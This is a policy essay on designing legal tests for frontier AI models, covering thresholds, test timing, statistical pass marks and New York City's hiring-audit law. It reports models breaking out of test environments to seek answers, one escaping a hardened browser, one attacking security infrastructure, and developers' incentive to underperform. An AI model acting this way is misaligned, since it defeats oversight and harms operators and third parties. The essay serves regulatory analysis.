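Drafters like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training it. Fifty thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running 40% of the time, reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The company can work out that date when it books the chips, and an inspector can check it against the data centre's records without access to the model. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $140 million, so a developer would not cross the threshold by accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, accepts that such proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies than a direct measure of ability.

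But compute is only a proxy for ability, and it is becoming less accurate. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. If training a model to a certain level of skill at finding software flaws takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, and an American developer could then build such a model without being required to test it.

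Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's answers, is a faster way to stay below the compute threshold. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of its teacher's output takes only 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. The student will be weaker overall, but it may come close to its teacher in the one skill the developer chose to copy. Testing the teacher isn't enough, because the student may lack the teacher's safeguards.

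A count of training compute also leaves out the compute that a customer spends running the model. If a model finds an exploitable flaw in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts give it an 87% chance of finding at least one. Brundage and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning and run-time compute have both grown in importance relative to pre-training. A legislature can include reinforcement learning in the count, as the FRONTIER Act does, but it can't include run-time compute, because the customer decides how long to run the model after training has finished.

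These problems would matter less if regulators could move the threshold freely. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it, while requiring the official to consider advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies will cross it without posing a danger, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The one-way rule presumably protects start-ups from wider regulation. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the Canary Institute's commentary on the bill, proposes allowing the threshold to be lowered but not raised. Allowing both would be better still.

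The obvious alternative is to trigger the duty by what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This catches the efficient model that compute misses. Unfortunately, a developer learns only after training whether the duty applies, and then has a reason to score badly. The definition also depends on the pace of progress, and its proponents acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. A specialised hacking model might escape as well, since its general scores could be poor. (It might also escape the FRONTIER Act at any amount of compute, because the Act covers only models with broad training data and general uses.)

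Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could use several triggers, any one of which would be enough. EU law already takes a similar approach, with a legal category that depends on a model's capabilities. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in that category, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

For the cyberattack clause, a drafter could cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus any smaller model that scores at least as high on a short hacking test as the weakest model above that threshold. The short test could apply to models trained with at least 10²³ operations, which is low enough to include the distilled student. Its score would only determine which models must take the full test.

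### Counting dollars

Audits are expensive, so most texts reserve the heavier duties for big companies. In the state laws, revenue only determines which developers count as "large", which in California means more than $500 million a year. The July FRONTIER Act has three tiers and measures money over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each release; incident reports |
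| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The Canary Institute's commentary puts roughly five companies in the top tier. Trahan's revised version may use different figures.

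An earlier draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum analysed, applied only to developers with more than $50 million of revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would have been exempt. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion when it had little more than a page of text on its website. According to the commentary, the July bill fixes the loophole because its lowest tier has no revenue test.

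The bill only partly covers laboratories with no revenue. One that spends $4 billion still falls in the lowest tier, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending, so it needs no framework or audit. It must publish a report only when it deploys a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party. If it keeps every model in-house, its main remaining duty is to report incidents. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the laboratory's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary would have to learn of the risk without an auditor's help.

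The simplest fix is to drop the revenue test from the large tier and keep the spending test. Spending is a better sign than sales of how capable a company's models are likely to be, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. The bill counts spending however accountants classify it, which makes it hard to disguise. The drafters should also revisit the definition of "affiliate", since each company's totals include those of its affiliates. The definition covers only control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

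### Before release, or on the day

A requirement must also specify when to test the model. Before training starts, a regulator can check only the developer's plans, such as its forecast of the model's abilities. Tests during training can catch a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the training, but the model will keep changing after the test. A test just before release examines something close to the final product, but it comes when customers are waiting and the company least wants to find a problem.

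Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A developer might test after each doubling of training compute, or whenever the model gets a new tool. These evaluations can be automatic and need not meet the Code's standards of rigour. Signatories must carry out the full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, which gives the regulator some warning.

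American rules are looser about when a developer must report. The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act let a developer publish its report on a new model at the same time as it releases the model. This is tolerable if the model runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but not if the company publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A 30-day wait between report and release would deal with this, at least for open models.

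The bill's audits happen yearly and its IVO reports every six months, regardless of when models are released, though an IVO may report more often. A developer could release a model the week after one report, and customers might use it for months before the next.

Other proposals in Congress, including the MONITOR Act, would require a check before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

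### Models that only the company uses

A leading laboratory's strongest model is often not yet available to the public. It may already be writing code for the company's own systems, sometimes without the filters that customers will get, and thieves could steal its weights. If the cyberattack clause applies only at release, it doesn't cover these risks, even though the word "anyone" in the clause surely includes employees.

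OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 its models, including one it had not released, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for the answers to the test. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model. A duty to test before internal use would not have prevented the break-in either, because it happened during a test. A rule that requires testers to draw out a model's hacking ability should therefore also require them to contain the model while they do so.

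Most texts deal with internal use indirectly. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and the company sends the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The IVO's assessment also covers internal use. None of these provisions requires the developer to finish a test before staff get access. The EU Code applies throughout development and counts internal use as use of the model, but its only deadline for the full assessment is before the model goes on the market, so a model that never does might get only the lighter tests.

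The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its embedded government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the present pace.

Any such rule has to define when internal deployment begins. A workable definition might be the moment when staff can use the model for anything other than building and testing it, or when it can act on systems outside a sealed test environment. The first time anyone runs the model is too early, because developers run models constantly during training. The rule also has to distinguish external testing from external deployment. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with outsiders for the "primary purpose" of developing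 or evaluating it, so a company could give a model to 500 business customers, call the programme an evaluation, and argue that it had not deployed the model.

### When an update needs a new test

Developers keep changing their models after the first test, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Testing every change in full would be impossible, so the state laws and the FRONTIER Act require a new report only after a "substantial modification".

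The July bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The definition is nearly circular, because developers would need it to decide whether a change makes an assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write proper criteria.

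Those criteria will have to cover training as well as deployment. Suppose a developer gives its model another month of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, then offers it to the same customers under the same name. Deployment has not changed, so the update triggers a report only if the developer concedes that the result is a *new* model.

For the cyberattack clause, a change matters if it could raise the attackers' chance of success. Examples include more training, a tool for running programs, a higher limit on run time or a weaker filter. Small changes may add up to a large one, so each new version should be compared with the last version that went through the full test rather than the one before it. A regulator might require a new test once the developer has increased the training compute by 10% or the score on the short hacking test has risen by five points.

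### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

Full tests would also be wasteful for a model that adds no danger, such as a smaller and cheaper version of one that outsiders examined a month ago. The Code therefore excuses a "similarly safe or safer" model from independent external evaluation. The exemption works one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. The developer compares it with a "safe reference model" and has to satisfy three conditions:

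- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on short, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The choice of reference model is one weak point. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025. An older model can therefore qualify even if no outsider tested it, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters more for the cheaper models that companies release alongside their flagships, because the newest flagships are much more capable than any model from mid-2025.

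The benchmarks are another weakness, because a short benchmark is unlikely to show whether a model can carry out a long attack. Two models might both score 97% on a quiz about hacking even though only one of them can carry out such an attack. The condition about known differences has a similar flaw, since a developer who never checks whether the new model tries to break out of its test environment will not know of any difference in that behavior.

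The Code lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, so small steps can add up here too. Its requirement that a reference model has completed the full assessment should prevent this, but the Code doesn't make clear whether an assessment without outside evaluators counts as complete. Anyone who reviews a claim of similarity should trace it back to a model that outsiders tested.

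The developer itself decides whether the two models are similar, and it saves time and money if it decides they are. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The Code's rule for this situation doesn't require it to withdraw the new model in the meantime. A drafter who borrows this exemption could have the outside evaluator decide whether the models are similar, using the harder tests from the reference model's assessment.

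## Deciding what counts as passing

A requirement to test a covered model must also state which scores pass. A *risk threshold* limits the harm a model may cause, for example by allowing no model to add more than $2 billion a year to the expected damage from attacks on power grids. A *capability threshold* sets a level of ability, such as finding a usable flaw in the grid's control equipment 19% of the time. A *safeguard requirement* specifies how well protections must work once a model reaches that level, for instance that they must keep seven in ten criminal groups from getting useful help.

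These figures are invented, but they are related. A drafter who picks a risk threshold can calculate the other two figures from it, given some assumptions about the attackers.

### From acceptable harm to a test score

Return to the four-stage attack on the grid, in which criminals without the model succeed 1.8% of the time. Assume that 20 groups try each year and that a success costs $2 billion. If the legislature tolerates $2 billion a year of added harm, the chance of success with the model, p₁, must satisfy

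20 × (p₁ − 1.8%) × $2 billion ≤ $2 billion

so p₁ can be at most 6.8%. If the model helps only with finding a flaw, and the group finds one with probability q, its overall chance is 0.9 × q × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36q. This stays below 6.8% as long as q is below about 19%, which is the capability threshold.

A model that finds a flaw half the time is well over that line. It raises the overall chance of success to 18% and adds about $6.5 billion of expected harm a year. The safeguard requirement is therefore to stop about 69% of the groups, which would bring the added harm down to $2 billion.

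The weak point is again the unknown number of groups. The capability threshold falls to about 8% with 100 groups instead of 20, and rises to about 61% with 5. The same political decision about acceptable harm could therefore produce a very strict or very lenient test.

### Why experts can't supply the missing numbers

The usual remedy is to ask experts for estimates. Experts know a lot about how attacks work, but there is little evidence that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of rare catastrophes.

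History doesn't help much. If four years passed without an attack of this kind, the record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of three attacks every four years. A quiet decade would also do little to show which of two experts was right. If one put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%, the first would expect ten quiet years with 90% probability and the second with 99%. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained, but forecasters of catastrophes get almost no such feedback.

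Breaking the attack into stages makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but multiplying the stages' probabilities also multiplies their errors. If an expert gives each of four stages a 20% chance when the true chance is 40%, the overall estimate will be one-sixteenth of the true figure. Averaging many experts' estimates removes only the errors they don't share, and experts who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues probably share many.

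I think the estimates are still useful because they show which assumptions matter most. But a drafter should ask for ranges, with reasons for them, and not make a single figure the pass mark.

### The lines that laboratories have drawn

Most laboratories set their thresholds by what a model can do, because abilities are easier to test than the probability of harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, most of which describe dangerous levels of capability to compare with test results.

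OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model may give material technical help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a general goal.

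The four criminals belong in Tier 2, so a drafter who copied the top tier into the cyberattack clause would let through a model that turns amateurs into competent attackers, as long as it needed a person to guide it. OpenAI calls its tiers measurable, as the Code of Practice requires, but it attaches no number to "many" or "reasonably hardened", so two honest auditors could place the same model in different tiers.

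Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" using the derivation above, but without the arithmetic. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific about tests, and says the company can't yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a qualitative risk threshold, and its strictness depends on who judges the argument.

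Competitors can also affect where companies draw these lines. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment from its current policy, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. When Google judges the remaining risk of a release, it considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. Both arguments have some merit, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

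A fixed baseline prevents part of this slide. OpenAI's second biological and chemical tier compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. OpenAI's cyber tiers include no such date, but the cyberattack clause should include one.

The European Commission's Code sets some limits on these choices. A signatory must define at least one tier that its model has not reached and justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it must act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. Its safety margin must allow for weaknesses in the tests, later gains in the model's ability, and people getting around safeguards. The Code lets the signatory decide how large the margin should be.

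### Two ways to pass

A developer can try to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or accept that the model has the ability and show that its safeguards are good enough. Google's framework allows both routes.

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, testers need tasks that any model with that capability would do well on. If the model does badly despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities, it probably lacks the capability. A high score doesn't show that the model has it, because the tasks may be easier than a real attack. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

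On the second route, the developer needs evidence about the safeguards. For a model at a critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes them as an aspiration for AI and says that making them equally rigorous is hard because each new level of capability adds complexity.

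Unlike a finding that the filters work, a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability still applies if the weights are stolen or staff use the model without filters. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, though it assesses the security of the weights separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, is stricter at its highest level, called Critical. At that level, it requires safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

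### When the tests run out

OpenAI had judged its earlier models to be at the level below Critical for cyberattack capability. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model, based on early results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could use tools.

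OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of both the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The safeguards required substantial computing power, with the new monitoring using roughly 20% as much as the computation it monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a test has become too easy, and OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led work, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took control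 of the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released the model anyway, on 3 September, after strengthening its safeguards and limiting access to the most advanced cyber abilities. This was consistent with its framework, under which reaching the threshold triggers protections but doesn't ban release. But when OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of what counted as passing when the model was already finished and waiting for release.

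Anthropic faced a similar problem with a different ability. Its policy at the time required extra evidence of safety for any model that could automate AI research to a specified degree. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though its rules did not strictly require one.

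The two companies handled doubt differently. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic judged that its model was below the threshold, then did some of the work required for models above it. OpenAI's approach is easier to audit because an auditor only has to check whether the company showed that the model was below the threshold, not whether its doubts were large enough to matter.

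### How many trials a pass mark needs

Even a good test gives an uncertain answer. If a model solves a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate from about 30% to 50%. OpenAI's new test has 20 tasks, and a model that solves 10 of them could have a true rate from about 27% to 73%. If a rule restricted any model that solved more than half of 20 tasks, which models it restricted would depend heavily on luck.

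The experiment with forty volunteers has the same problem. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 20 is uncertain by about 16 points either way. A measured difference of 5 points would pass the ten-point rule, although the model's true effect could be as large as 21 points. To reduce the uncertainty to 5 points, the testers would need about 190 people in each group.

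When a model has no failures in a test, the formula above wrongly gives a margin of zero. The rule of three works better here. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security infrastructure, when given the chance, instead of solving its assigned task. Astra made no attempts, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of tests. OpenAI did not state the number of trials in the announcement's text. With 50 trials, Astra's true rate could still be nearly 6%, and with 1,000 it could be 0.3%. If customers ran a million similar tasks a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 attempts a day.

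Detecting a small difference between failure rates takes a large sample. Suppose a safeguard is acceptable if it fails on 1% of harmful requests but not if it fails on 2%. The table shows the effect of different pass marks with 1,000 independent trials.

| Failures allowed | Chance that a 2% safeguard passes | Chance that a 1% safeguard is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5% | 54% |
| 12 | 4% | 21% |
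| 14 | 10% | 8% |
| 16 | 22% | 3% |

So about 1,000 trials are enough to separate the two rates with tolerable errors. Comparing two safeguards takes about 2,300 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Testers often write one harmful request and then reword it 19 times. If a test has 50 such families of 20 requests, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family, the 1,000 requests carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or roughly 150, independent ones. Zero failures would then support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 0.3%. OpenAI's 20 flaws were all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so results on them are better evidence about browsers than about power stations.

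An average success rate is not enough to predict how many tasks a model will solve with repeated attempts. A model that averages 10% might solve every task one time in ten, in which case ten attempts at each task will solve about 65% of them. Or it might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing. A pass rule should therefore require results for each task over several attempts.

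Attackers can keep trying too. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. If each try were independent, someone who made 30 would have a 93% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The real figure could be higher or lower, because attackers learn from their failures but may also run into other safeguards, such as filters and account checks. No sample size solves this problem, because the statistics describe the requests the testers chose, and attackers will look for ones they missed.

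### False passes and false fails

Each row of the table reduces one kind of mistake but allows more of another. A false pass puts a dangerous model on the market, and a false fail holds back a safe one. To choose a row, a drafter has to compare how much harm each mistake would do.

If a false pass costs $5 billion and a false fail costs $500 million, releasing the model makes sense only when the probability that it is dangerous is below about 9%. A developer that bears the full cost of a false fail but only a tenth of the cost of a false pass would release the model at any probability below 50%. This is probably the best reason not to let developers choose the error rates, even if they are honest and competent.

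A false fail is also easier to undo than a false pass. A developer can correct a false fail with a few more weeks of testing, but nobody can recall the weights of an open model once they are released. False fails still do harm, because defenders use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate security work. A strict pass mark is easier to justify if vetted defenders can get access in the meantime.

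### A rule for the cyberattack clause

The capability threshold for the clause was a 19% chance of finding a usable flaw. The pass mark has to be lower, because customers will build better tools around the model after the test. Google sets "alert thresholds" that should be triggered before a model can reach a critical level between assessments. It is hard to know how large a margin to leave. Anthropic's older policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up, but in 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

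For the clause, assume that better tools have recently raised scores on similar tasks by half every six months, and that the next full test is six months away. Dividing 19% by 1.5 gives just under 13%, which a cautious drafter might round down to 12%. The testers then give the model 300 flaw-finding tasks on equipment from many manufacturers. If it solves at most 26, its true rate is probably below 12%, because a model with a true rate of 12% would have no more than a 5% chance of solving so few. This assumes that the model alone does about as well as four criminals using it. A smaller study with volunteers should check that assumption.

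The drafter can now write the decision rule before anyone sees a result:

- If the model solves 26 tasks or fewer, it passes for six months.
- If it solves more, or if the test turns out to be invalid (because the answers had leaked, for example), the developer must treat the model as over the threshold and test its safeguards.
- Sixty teams with the criminals' level of skill then spend a week trying to get useful help from the finished product. The model passes if no more than 12 succeed, which is good evidence that the safeguards stop at least 69% of such groups.
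- If more than 12 succeed, the developer may not release the model. It may try again after a documented change, with fresh tasks or new teams.

The limit on retries matters because a model just over the threshold has about a 4% chance of passing by luck on one attempt, and nearly a 20% chance over five. Fixing the rule in advance also prevents the developer from changing the threshold after seeing the score. Google's framework, however, allows the company to reset an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

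The safeguard test has a weakness that adding more teams wouldn't fix. If one team finds a trick that works for everyone and posts it online, the share of groups that get through could jump from 20% to nearly 100% overnight. The clause should therefore also set a deadline for the developer to block a published trick, and suspend the pass if the developer misses it.

### Who draws the line

Apart from New York City's and China's rules for narrower products, the regimes described earlier mostly let developers set their own thresholds. Developers justify this by citing their expertise and speed. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

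Critics reply that a company shouldn't write the rules for its own products. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. Their letter, ARI (2026), argues that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and calls for mandatory independent audits.

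The dispute is largely about how much power outsiders should have, since the companies themselves don't argue for complete self-regulation. Anthropic's policy says that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

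*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves, and it would never allow the Commerce Department to define a "safe" model. To block a release, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to its judgement or the evaluators'. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he credits it with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

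Developers may know best which score on which test corresponds to a 19% chance of finding a flaw. But how much harm to tolerate and what error rates to accept are political choices, like the baseline, and a government can make them without choosing any benchmarks.

Such rules need not go out of date as quickly as developers fear. OpenAI described its top cyber tier in almost the same words in its governance framework and in its September decision on Astra, even though the model had by then saturated one of the benchmarks. A law could define the dangerous ability in words, set numerical limits on error rates, and let a regulator replace the tasks once models can solve them all.

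## Two laws that fix the test in numbers: hiring tools in New York City and chatbots in China

New York City and China already put numbers in their testing rules, though the rules cover hiring software and chatbots rather than dangerous abilities. New York's law specifies the calculation without setting a pass mark. In China, companies must reach set pass marks on questions they can write themselves. New York's law has been in force long enough for researchers to see how employers use the freedom it leaves them.

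### New York's formula

Local Law 144's yearly bias audit, required since July 2023, covers tools that screen job applicants or staff up for promotion. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The formula comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

impact ratio = selection rate for a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

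The selection rate is the share of applicants in a category whom the tool moves forward. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. To keep the table short, suppose 400 people from two racial groups apply for a job.

| Category | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
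| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

Women as a whole advance at 39% and men at 45%, a ratio of 0.87, and the ratio between Black and White applicants is the same. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In this example, only the combined race and sex categories fall below 0.8.

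When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio is 48% ÷ 52%, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 people, and 28 of them are men, 6% of women and 14% of men advance. The ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.43, and the audit need not report it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic for this reason.

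### What the formula leaves open

The law sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result may keep using the tool once it has posted the figures, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could have perfect ratios.

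Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score 30% of the weight, and interviews and experience 35% each, is exempt as long as the score can't overrule the rest. Another employer using the same software has to commission an audit if it gives the score 40% and the other two criteria 30% each.

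The audit's results also depend on which data the auditor uses. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, but they may pool records from several employers, so an employer with 200 applicants can have little effect on results calculated from 20,000. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use "test data", which the rule defines only as data that isn't historical. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. In a large sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

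So even a law this specific leaves much for the auditor to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists such decisions: how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What employers did

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 Cornell students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers in the sample were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

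These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

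Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can cost less than posting it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff win much more in a discrimination case.

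Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two by sex, seven by race or ethnicity and 14 combined). If nine in 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of full audits would include at least one.

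More surprisingly, 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1. This should be impossible, because the formula puts the most selected category in the denominator. Auditors had disagreed about which categories to leave out when identifying the most selected one, so they got inconsistent results from the same simple formula.

Missing data caused more trouble, because in 83% of audits the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If another 20 applicants of unknown race were all Black and none advanced, the rate for Black applicants would fall to 45 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.75. In this kind of worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead resemble the known ones, the figure is 28%.

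### What the city missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a firm that performs these bias audits. State staff re-examined 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. The city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

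All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison shows how carefully the city reads audits but not how many employers failed to publish a required one. The city relies mainly on complaints to find those employers. When state staff phoned in test complaints, most never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the 17 it had missed. The Comptroller concluded that the city has the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely uses it, whereas Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the city no such power.

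Little seems to have changed since. When the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed employment rules in August, the development they highlighted for Local Law 144 was still the Comptroller's report. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees but does not make the test stricter.

### China's question banks

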